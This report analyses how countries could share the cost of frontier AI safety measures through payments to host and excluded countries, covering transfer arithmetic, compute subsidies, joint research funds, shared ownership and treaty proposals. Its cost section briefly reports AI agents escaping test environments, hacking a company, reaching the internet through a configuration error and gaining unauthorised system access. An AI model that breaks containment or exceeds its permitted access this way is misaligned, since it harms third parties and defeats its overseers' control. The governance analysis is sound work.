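# Sharing the cost of AI safety measures between countries: payments to host countries and excluded countries

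## What would countries be paying each other for?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build them, but an accident or misuse could do harm almost anywhere. An AI safety measure is a step that lowers the risk of serious harm from AI, such as testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, monitoring what it does, delaying it, or limiting the size of a training run. These steps take time and money, and the country that takes them bears the cost while people elsewhere get part of the benefit. That mismatch is the reason to consider international transfers, which are money, technology or access that one country or fund gives another country to cover a cost or secure its participation. A precedent from climate policy is the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which issued credits for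 emission-reducing projects in developing countries.

Two groups of countries could claim such payments. A host country is one where companies develop frontier AI or run the computing for it. Few countries are hosts. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) noted in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that virtually all the major firms were American, Chinese or British. An excluded country is one that an agreement, an export rule or a lack of resources keeps out of frontier development. A host would want payment for more careful or slower development, while an excluded country would want payment for staying out of it.

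### Three kinds of cost

The incremental cost of a measure is the extra cost of doing something safely, compared with what the developer would otherwise have done. Testing, security and oversight are mostly incremental costs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fullest account of how OpenAI then changed its training is its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI built a monitoring system in which detectors that use little compute inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more. It put the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute (the computing used to run a model). This is not a share of the company's total computing, and OpenAI said it varies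 a good deal between workloads. There were also one-off costs, whose total is unknown. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought the computing for investigating the hack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Opportunity cost is the value of what someone gives up by holding back. For example, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it wrote its August post. In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again halted training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier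 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI did not give a figure for the August delay, writing only of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The other well-documented case is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for the same work, and the product teams stopped building most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for going back by early summer. Also in April, the company froze changes to its production training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns, for about a month. After discovering in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, it paused the higher-risk environments for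 several weeks, and it had still not restarted some of them at the end of August. The engineers presumably drew the same salaries throughout, but Anthropic gave up whatever they would otherwise have built. That opportunity cost does not appear on any invoice, so it is much harder to audit than a monitoring bill.

The third cost is building the capacity to take part at all. A country cannot test models or check a developer's claims without computing power and an agency with trained staff. Few countries have these for any dangerous technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a biosecurity initiative's finding that 94% of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research, which is research with both peaceful and harmful applications. That figure does not measure AI oversight, but there is little reason to expect a newer field to do better. Unlike the other two costs, a country may have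 to meet this one before it can carry out any safety measure that someone else might pay for.

### When a company's cost becomes a country's

All the 2026 examples are company costs. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the pauses as their own decisions, and neither mentions compensation from a government. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company will not pass its monitoring costs directly to customers, so at first they reduce its own margins.

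A loss to a company need not be a loss to its country. If customers tire of waiting for OpenAI's next model and switch to Anthropic's, OpenAI loses revenue but the United States as a whole does not. If a government rule holds back every developer in the country, however, customers have no domestic alternative, and their business may move abroad, along with any scientific or military lead that came with it. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, which it says needs coordination between government and industry. A country, as opposed to a firm, has something to be compensated for when the pacing is across the field.

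Governments may already have begun asking AI companies to pause research. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026), a daily news briefing of 4 December, relays a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. This account is second-hand, and the agency makes and breaks codes, so it may not have had other countries' safety in mind.

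The scale of a halt also matters. The same briefing reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at $50 billion, and that South Korea's Kospi share index fell 5.2% and Nasdaq futures 2.6% on the news. The briefing attributes the stall to a weak product launch, not a safety measure, and one day's share prices are a crude gauge of economic harm. Still, a halt much longer than two weeks at a developer of that size would plausibly hurt investors and suppliers well beyond the company, including some in countries that host no frontier AI.

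### Safety as a public good

Economists call a good public when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut others out of it. A stable climate is the standard example. A satellite network meets only the first condition, because the operator can refuse service. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most direct treatment of how far AI safety fits this definition.

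If a developer prevents a catastrophe, the outcome benefits everyone, including those who contributed nothing. OpenAI's September pause produced a small example. While attacking their own test environments to find weak points, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool inside widely used web software. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February without releasing a new version, and they have since issued updates. Everyone who runs that software is now a little safer at OpenAI's expense.

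Benefits of this sort invite free-riding, which means enjoying what others pay for without contributing. Blomquist and colleagues explain that companies spend too little on safety because they bear its costs but cannot capture all its benefits, and states have the same incentive. The incentive is stronger between rivals. A state that spends on safety may fear that its competitor will put the same resources into offensive capability or economic advantage, so both neglect safety although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

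The inputs to AI safety fit the definition of a public good less well. Computing, research money and specialist staff are rival goods, since an engineer testing one model can't test another at the same time, and whoever controls them can withhold them. Safety is therefore only partly a public good, and under a payment scheme countries would mostly be paying for private inputs to get a public result.

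Where the money should go depends on how the good comes about, and Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three patterns. Some safety measures, such as common testing standards, are aggregate efforts that need broad participation because developers may otherwise move to places with lighter rules. Others depend on the weakest link, because unsafe development in any one country can endanger the rest, as a disease can spread from a single place. This would direct money to the countries with the least capacity. A best-shot good needs only one success. For example, a new method for proving that a system behaves as intended would serve everybody once somebody found it, so it makes sense to pay whoever is most likely to find it, who is probably already in a rich host country.

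A further difficulty, which climate policy mostly does not have, is that some safety work also makes AI more powerful, and some of it requires powerful AI. Blomquist and colleagues call this the safety-capability paradox. They think some safety work can be separated from capability, such as testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. They regard other work as closely tied to capability, including alignment research (the effort to make systems do what people intend), improvements in reliability, and methods for overseeing systems at scale. Interpretability research, which looks inside a model to see how it works, might improve oversight and also help someone build a riskier application.

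The distinction matters to a payer because money for shutdown mechanisms buys safety, while money for reliability also buys the recipient a better product, which the payer may regret if the recipient is a strategic rival. The host also has commercial reasons to do reliability work without payment. Payments also give developers another reason to describe capability work as safety work, which Blomquist and colleagues discuss as "safety-washing". Technology transfers to an excluded country raise the same problem, because a sophisticated safety tool may carry some of the capability the exclusion was meant to contain.

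### A worked example

Suppose a measure costs a host country 10. It reduces expected harm (the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability) by 6 for the host and by 9 for other countries. The numbers are illustrative, and the unit does not matter.

If the host acts alone, it spends 10 to save 6 and ends up 4 worse off, so it does not act, even though the world would benefit by 15, with 9 of that going to other countries. If those countries pay the host a transfer T, the host's net gain is T − 4 and theirs is 9 − T, so both sides gain when T is strictly between 4 and 9. The total net gain is 5 whatever the value of T, and the transfer only determines how it is divided. At 6.5, each side is 2.5 better off.

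The same calculation applies to an excluded country. If staying out of frontier development costs it 5 in lost opportunities, while the lower risk is worth 2 to it and 8 to the others, it ends up 3 worse off without a transfer. With a transfer of T, its net gain is T − 3 and the others' is 8 − T, so both sides gain from any transfer between 3 and 8.

If a safety measure costs a country c, saves it b and saves other countries B, the country adopts it without being paid when b is greater than c. When b is smaller than c, the other countries can pay it to adopt the measure and leave both sides better off only if b + B is greater than c. The payment must be between c − b and B.

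A fund that reimbursed the host's full incremental cost would pay 10 for something worth 9 to its members. They would be right to refuse, even though a payment of 5 or 6 would suit everyone. Payment is pointless where b already exceeds c. If the measure had saved the host 11, for example, it would have gone ahead without a transfer. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, mention states that form a "privileged group", able and willing to provide a public good whatever others contribute.

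Other measures cost more than all their beneficiaries together would pay. If the host's cost were 16 instead of 10, for example, no transfer would work. A long halt by a leading power may be one of these measures. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

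The arithmetic also rests on assumptions that would often fail.

- **Known values.** Everyone knows the 6 and the 9. In practice the host has every reason to understate its own benefit. If it can persuade the payers that the measure saves it only 2, the lowest payment it will seem to need rises from 4 to 8. Estimates of expected harm from AI are also far less certain than these round numbers.
- **Verifiable conduct.** The payers can see whether the host does what it promised. If they pay 6 and the host quietly carries on as before, they are 6 poorer and no safer.
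- **Payers who do not free-ride.** "Other countries" act as one. Suppose instead that there are nine of them, each gaining 1 and each asked for 0.5, which makes 4.5 in all. If one stays out, the host receives 4 and only breaks even. If two stay out, it receives 3.5 and the deal collapses. Each country would like to be the one that stays out.

The sums measure only whether each side is better off than before, but competing states also care who gains more. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that economic transfers to countries outside the club of AI powers may need to come with security guarantees.

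One can also object to paying hosts at all, since in the example the host is exposing other countries to harm worth 9 and they are paying it to stop. Many people would say that whoever creates a risk should pay to contain it. Blomquist and colleagues similarly warn that talk of a global public good may dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and states. The arithmetic shows which payments would leave both sides better off, but not which side ought to pay. The objection is much weaker for payments to an excluded country, which may have created none of the risk.

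### Which arrangements create excluded countries

Whether there are excluded countries to pay depends on the form of governance. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the forms by who enforces the rules (professional bodies, states or an international organisation) and by when the rules apply (as people develop a technology, as it spreads or as they use it). This gives nine types, and they add the possibility that one actor pulls ahead. The table groups the types by what they mean for exclusion. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss the "have-nots" of non-proliferation and of national standards; the other entries are inferences from how each arrangement works.

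| Arrangement | How it works | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Professional norms | Researchers and firms restrain one another, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA | No country by rule |
| National standards | States regulate use and align their rules with like-minded states | Other states, from decisions but not from development |
| Verifiable limits | States cap development, and states or an international body check compliance | No country by design; those at the frontier give up most |
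| Non-proliferation ("NPT+") | A small club keeps the technology and stops its spread | Every country outside the club |
| International monopoly | One body alone develops the most advanced systems | Every country without a say in that body |
| De facto hegemony | One actor gains a lead that others cannot close | Every country but the leader's |

Exclusion is most deliberate under NPT+, which Emery-Xu and colleagues name after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It combines a ban on spreading the technology, norms of use among countries that have it, and economic help to compensate those that do not. Under the nuclear treaty, similarly, states without weapons accept inspections and receive help with peaceful nuclear energy. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries outside an AI club to bear significant economic costs, because the restricted technology also has civilian uses, and to protest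 if nobody compensates them. Firms inside the club would also press to sell to them. Compensation would therefore partly serve to hold the arrangement together, and it would be easier to provide if countries could enjoy the benefits of AI without possessing the technology or its riskiest inputs.

However, a club is not obliged to compensate anyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a non-proliferation regime can work without the consent of those it restricts, citing US controls on semiconductor technology as an example. The US uses these controls to exclude countries without striking a bargain with them.

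Many countries are outside frontier development for a simpler reason: they cannot afford it. In 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues put the cost of computing for many frontier applications on the order of $100 million, and remarked that economies of scale had already left small nations at the mercy of larger ones. Such a country gives up almost nothing by promising not to build frontier AI, and the promise is worth almost nothing to others, so with these values the example leaves no range to bargain over. The country's claim to benefit sharing, meaning wider international access to the gains from AI, has to rest on fairness or on something else the paying countries want, such as help in enforcing the rules.

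## What has been proposed for countries that host AI development?

A treaty fund could compensate host countries directly for the cost of safety measures, but several proposals are less direct. One would change the price developers pay for compute. Another would pool money for safety research that every developer could use. Two more would spread ownership of frontier AI across many countries, so that the host bears only part of the loss when development slows.

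### Changing the price of compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race to develop a dangerous technology. The players are developers, not countries. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so one with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets it and every player suffers a loss.

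The term "safety tax" comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It isn't a tax that a government collects, but the extra cost of deploying a system that does what people intend instead of an equivalent one that doesn't. Jensen and colleagues express it through two formulas:

- **Performance:** p = B · X_p^β
- **Safety:** s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute a developer uses for performance and for safety. A and B measure how productive that compute is, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow as the developer adds more. The safety tax is θ. If θ is 2, a 1% improvement in performance lowers safety by about 2% unless the developer uses more compute for safety. θ could be zero or negative for a product such as a self-driving car, if customers only buy cars that are both capable and safe. The odds of avoiding a disaster are s, so s = 9 means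 a 90% chance of avoiding one.

An outsider who wants fewer disasters but has no authority over AI developers may still be able to change what they pay for compute. This could be a chip or cloud supplier with market power, or a government using industrial policy. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud companies already give some AI firms special terms. Either the supplier pays for such a discount in lost revenue, or a government pays for it with a subsidy. If the payer and the developer are in different countries, the discount is an international transfer. The host promises nothing in return, which is a weakness because a developer can use the discounted compute to move faster as easily as to improve safety. Jensen and colleagues leave the study of discounts tied to a promised level of safety to later research.

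If the developers are identical and all pay the same price, a higher price makes the world safer when θ is greater than α/β, and less safe when θ is smaller. Suppose cheaper compute leads a developer to multiply both kinds of spending by c. Its safety is then multiplied by c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 2, doubling all spending multiplies safety by about 0.71, so a 90% chance of avoiding disaster falls to 86%. With θ at 0.5, the same doubling raises the chance to 91%. Cheaper compute for everyone therefore helps only where the safety tax is low. Where it is high, the supplier should charge more, which adds to the hosts' costs. Jensen and colleagues think a substantial safety tax is probably more likely, but they acknowledge that far less research has been done on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

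A supplier that can charge each developer a different price can make compute so cheap for one of them that the others can hardly compete. The favoured developer can then stop worrying about the race and spend heavily on safety. In the model, the chance of disaster then falls towards zero, although a modest discount can raise that chance. The result also assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. A developer that wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake might keep spending on performance after its rivals had dropped out.

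The choice of whom to help is less obvious when the discount is moderate. Jensen and colleagues computed examples in which the favoured developer pays half its rival's price. Suppose either developer could cause a disaster, but one is better at turning compute into performance. When the safety tax is low, it is better to help the weaker developer, which would otherwise neglect safety to keep up. When the tax is moderately high, it is better to help the stronger one, because a longer lead relieves the pressure on it. When the tax is very high, the best policy in their example is to help neither.

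A discount on safety is sometimes more useful to give to the less careful developer, so a country may do better to send money to the host whose developers worry least. This depends partly on what "careful" means. If it means believing that safety is difficult to achieve, helping the careful developer is better when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When their beliefs are closer together, helping the rival can be better. If "careful" means expecting a disaster to do more harm, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer, because a discount for the careful one provokes its rival into cutting corners, while the careful one cuts far fewer when the rival gets the discount.

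Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for selected values, mostly with two players, and they say the claims are not strict mathematical results. The model is more useful as evidence that a compute subsidy can backfire than as a guide to who should get one.

### Paying for safety research together

Funding a laboratory jointly would avoid the need to choose which developer to favour. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have its own compute and engineers and would recruit leading researchers to work on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues expected the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead it at first,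 with broader membership later.

The Project's members would be paying for knowledge. Ho and colleagues see the Project as a way for everyone to contribute to a public good, and it would publish its safety findings for anyone to use. Members could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join. In the compute model, good research would raise A or lower θ for every developer. Host countries would receive no cash, but safety would cost their developers less.

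In return, the Project would need access to the developers' most advanced models, which is the hardest part of the bargain. Researchers with access might copy a model or learn how to reproduce it, which would threaten the developer's business and could spread dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership and giving researchers only the access their work requires. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous abilities through an API, which lets them send requests to the model without seeing inside it. Interpretability research requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but may not require the newest model. Ho and colleagues also worry that the Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, and do not claim it would be the best way to fund this research.

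The closest thing to cost sharing between countries so far is a grant programme. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund launched in 2025 that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund can also provide compute and API credits. Its backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropic foundations, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so some of the money comes from the companies that create the risk. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the first grants went to projects in eight countries.

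A grant programme leaves researchers where they are, so it doesn't take staff from the companies as a central laboratory might. It also requires much less of host countries than the Safety Project would. But it is small, with the whole first round coming to only a few times what outside experts thought OpenAI had spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face hack. It may also be short-lived. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round for that summer, but according to the fund's page, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

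Governments have also pooled expertise. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of institutes from ten members, including the US, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on testing AI in July. Shared guidance saves each country some of the work of designing its own tests. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has dropped "safety" from its name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the American institute and its industry consortium have also dropped the word, and that the consortium has changed its scope, although it will still work on testing and on chemical and biological security. Countries that pay jointly for safety would first have to agree with the US, the largest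 host, on what the money would fund.

There has been more progress on access for outside evaluators. In September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies endorsed placing them inside their firms. More than 100 people then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on every frontier company to do so. The signatories want evaluators to keep editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. The payment rule would also be sensible for international transfers. If a host country's payment depends on a good safety report, the person writing the report should not earn more for a favorable one.

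### Sharing ownership

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a plan for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would resemble Intelsat, which began as an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network, with the member countries as its shareholders. Forethought published the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

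Under Forethought's proposal, the US would own 52% of the project. The eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would own 15% between them. Other governments and companies could buy 23%, and the last 10% would be reserved for countries that follow the project's rules. Members would pay for data centres and training runs, and receive profits in proportion to their investment. They would also agree not to train models using more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the calculations used) without the project's approval. The proposal does not provide for countries to buy and sell these approvals, as they could with tradable compute permits.

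As the main host, the US would have to give up some control. Half of the project's compute would be in other founding countries, and every founder's leadership would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The voting rule may constrain the US less than it seems to, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought all 23% of the shares available to buy and only voting shares counted, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. It could then meet the voting threshold alone, but would still need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

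Forethought gives several reasons for the US to accept. Partners would share the cost of the project, and Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. Partners would also bring skilled staff and a secure supply of chips. However, if the reserved 10% is a gift, the investors pay the whole cost for 90% of the returns. The US would then provide about 58% of the money for 52% of the profits, and the project would have to earn $111 for every $100 invested before its investors broke even.

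Shared ownership could change a host's decision about safety even without a separate payment. In the earlier example, a safety measure cost the host 10 and saved it 6, while saving other countries 9. If the 10 is lost profit from a project and the host owns 52% of that project, the host loses only 5.2 and gains 0.8 overall. The other owners lose 4.8, but they are also better off if they are the countries that save 9. The effect is the same as if they had paid the host 4.8. The host would support the measure with any stake below 60%.

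*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model that would divide costs in a similar way without a treaty. Companies would keep developing AI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to a cap such as 20% for any one country. This would need little new public money, and Bostrom thinks the current situation already roughly fits the model.

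As its part of the bargain, the host government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign investors to sell. Placing some data centres abroad would make the promise more believable, since the host could not seize everything. The host would keep its power to set safety rules, block a product or halt development until the company met certain standards.

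Foreign shareholders in an AI company would bear part of the cost of a halt that the host country ordered. But Bostrom points out that taxes on a company's profits go mainly to the country where it is incorporated, which weakens this effect. Suppose foreigners own half the shares, the host taxes profits at 20%, and a safety measure would save the host 6 but reduce profits by 10. The host would lose 2 in tax and its citizens would lose half of the remaining 8, for a total of 6. That equals the benefit, so the host would have no reason to act, whereas without the tax it would lose only 5.

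Neither plan pays the host specifically for safety. Investors' returns depend on profits, so a careful project pays the same dividend as a careless one that makes the same profit. Forethought expects safety to come from banning rival projects, which would give the remaining project time to slow down at dangerous moments. But the project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive earlier as a result. Bostrom leaves safety rules to the host. He suggests reserving the shares with the most votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, but this rewards the investors' countries rather than the host.

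Bostrom wants influential people around the world to have a stake in AI companies so that they would resist expropriation. The danger is that they would have the same reason to resist a long and expensive halt. Bostrom also acknowledges that owning shares would not be enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though he thinks it might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent.

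### Should outsiders pay the country that creates the risk?

One objection to paying host countries is that whoever creates a risk should pay to contain it. This objection is stronger when the hosts are rich, because a company of OpenAI's size can afford its own monitoring, and so can the country that taxes it. Subsidies also carry a practical risk, because in the compute model they can make the recipient or its competitors more dangerous.

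Supporters of paying host countries reply that a host may be able to afford a safety measure without having a reason to take it. Other countries cannot tax or regulate a company on the host's territory. If they pay, they get protection they would otherwise go without, and they may reasonably prefer this even if the host ought to have paid.

This reply works only for protection that would not be provided without payment. For example, paying for the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to make in 2026 would have bought no additional protection. The reply also assumes that outsiders have no cheaper way to get what they want, but some do. Forethought suggests that the countries the chip industry depends on could threaten to withhold machinery or to close their markets to American AI. The Netherlands might get a concession this way that a country outside the supply chain would have to pay for.

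The host's own government could also make its companies bear the cost. Jensen and colleagues discuss a model by Han and co-authors (2021) in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development both reduce risk under some conditions, though only the taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation. The model leaves out competition between countries, which gives each government a reason to regulate too lightly. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the US give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safer work if research by AI systems on AI itself crosses a danger threshold. To account for competition, they want to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage.

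On balance, the objection is strongest against giving cash or cheap compute to a leading developer, because the developer becomes more competitive and may do nothing for the payer. It is much weaker against joint research, because the payers can use the results themselves and a rich host or its companies can contribute too, as OpenAI did in Britain.

### Countries with data centres but no frontier laboratory

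A poorer country may host the computing for frontier AI while the developer, its profits and most of its staff are elsewhere. This could become more common. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reported that voters had backed restrictions on data centres or rejected new ones in 44 of the 45 local and state votes with complete counts. The newsletter predicts that construction will move to other states, and that even a nationwide ban would send it to other countries.

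The objection about rewarding whoever creates the risk has little force here, because the host country did not design the model and can't decide how carefully the developer trains it. The country earns something from the site, but most of the tax on the developer's profits goes elsewhere. It can guard the building, admit inspectors, check what the computers are doing and, as a last resort, cut the power. Bostrom regards assets on foreign soil as a source of leverage for the countries that hold them, though a poor government would take a considerable risk by seizing an American company's data centre.

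Payment for the ability to inspect would probably help such a country most. Ho and colleagues propose financial and technical support for countries that adopt international safety standards, as part of a separate governance organisation. In return, the country would apply the standards and perhaps accept monitoring. There is some philanthropic money for related work, but not much. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for research and other projects on how countries other than the US and China can help, including by building data centres, evaluating models and verifying agreements. Shared ownership would help less, because Forethought would put the project's data centres only in founding countries, all of them rich, and few poor governments could afford a significant number of Bostrom's shares.

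Suppose inspecting a data centre costs the host country 3 and lowers expected harm by 0.5 for itself and 6 for other countries. If the other countries pay the host between 2.5 and 6, both sides are better off. But if the developer can avoid inspection by moving to a neighbouring country, the payment may achieve nothing. The other countries would have to support inspection everywhere the developer might go, or persuade the developer's home country to require it wherever its companies operate. The home country also collects most of the tax, so it is the natural one to ask to fund the inspections.

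## What has been proposed for countries kept out of frontier development?

A country without a frontier laboratory has no risky training run to slow down, but it can agree not to build the most capable systems, or to build them only under rules that others accept, and ask for a share of AI's benefits in return. Most of the world accepted a similar bargain over nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The proposals for AI range from aid with a few conditions to a treaty that its members could enforce by attacking data centres as a last resort.

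### From aid to trade restrictions

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, surveyed what an excluded country might receive. A payer could share the resources needed to build AI, such as compute, data and engineering skills. It could instead share finished systems, for instance by subsidising access to a model over the internet. Or it could share money, which governments could raise by taxing AI companies, or which a public fund could pass on from dividends on shares it buys in those companies. Companies could also sign a "windfall clause", promising in advance to give away part of their profits if these become enormous.

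Some people who call for benefit sharing want faster growth in poor countries, and others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves. Neither aim requires the recipient to promise anything. A leading AI state can share benefits out of self-interest, by making its help conditional on the recipient joining a safety agreement. It can also use the help to reduce what countries lose by falling behind in the AI race, so that fewer feel they have to compete. Dennis and colleagues leave the terms open, including whether every state should get an equal share or whether shares should depend on population or need.

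Cullen O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes an alliance based on this idea. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own frontier AI industries and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also work together to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. In Dennis and colleagues' description, this includes keeping high-risk models away from non-members.

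*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies more on trade than on aid. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies, for meeting minimum standards of oversight. Countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions. The proposal is modeled on the international bodies for aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

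Sanctions usually suffer from free-riding, so Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by coordinating with each other. A poor country could join at low cost, particularly if the certifying organisation inspected companies on the country's behalf. That organisation or a separate one would also share safe AI technology.

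Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025). Under the agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Under its draft treaty, the US, China and every other member would stop large training runs and much AI research, possibly for decades. The paper defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

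| Proposal | What a country gets | What it has to do | What it risks by breaking the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit sharing, as Dennis and colleagues describe it | AI resources, access to systems, or money | Whatever the payer asks, such as following safety standards | Losing the benefits |
| Chips for Peace | A share in the benefits of safe frontier AI | Regulate frontier AI at home and help keep it from non-members | Treatment as a non-member |
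| Certification, from Trager and colleagues | Open trade in AI products and chips, and help with inspections | Meet minimum standards and perhaps enforce the trade bans | Import bans and chip controls |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips | Have its regulation certified | Losing chip imports |
| MIRI draft, from Scher and colleagues | Supervised chips and continued use of existing AI | Stop large training runs and restricted research, and accept inspectors | Sanctions, loss of hardware, sabotage or military attack |

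Most of these proposals require a country to regulate AI, not to stay out of frontier development. Regulation costs a country with no AI industry very little, and under Trager's scheme or Belfield's, a certified country could build frontier AI if it had the money. Only the MIRI draft requires countries to stop frontier development entirely, including those in the lead.

### What the MIRI draft gives a country that stops

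None of the draft's fifteen articles provides for paying a state to stop frontier development. Scher and colleagues do discuss compensating people and companies that own chips. A government could buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored buildings. The central body's regular budget would come from the members of its Executive Council, at first only the US and China, so other members would not have to contribute to it. They would still have to find and register their chips within 120 days and set up an agency to police research.

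In return, a member country would mainly get permission to own or run AI chips in quantity under supervision, which non-members could not do. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues regard the right to make and hold chips without provoking a hostile response as an incentive to join. They also mention "security and access to AI infrastructure" as possible inducements. In an early stage of their plan, countries would pool resources so that they could benefit from advances in AI without running their own programmes. They give no amount or timetable for either idea.

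A member could train models freely up to 10^22 FLOP. It would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and a special exemption to train above that. It could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The leaders would also stop, which matters to a country outside the frontier because much of what it loses by staying out comes from falling further behind.

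Whether these proposals benefit a country depends on its starting point. Many countries can already buy AI chips without joining an agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values unrestricted access to chips at 10, supervised access at 7 and no access at 2. Once the agreement is in force, joining is worth 5 more than staying out. But the country is still 3 worse off than before the agreement, unless it values the lower risk of catastrophe at more than 3. It would get most of that lower risk whether it joined or not, so the reason to sign is the threatened loss of chips.

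Dennis and colleagues describe how benefit sharing could become coercive. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for an agreement that preserves its lead. The same concern applies to the schemes of Trager and Belfield. These schemes can still be justified, since a country that imports chips and regulates nothing may be putting others at risk. But market access is a poor substitute for compensation if the country already had that access.

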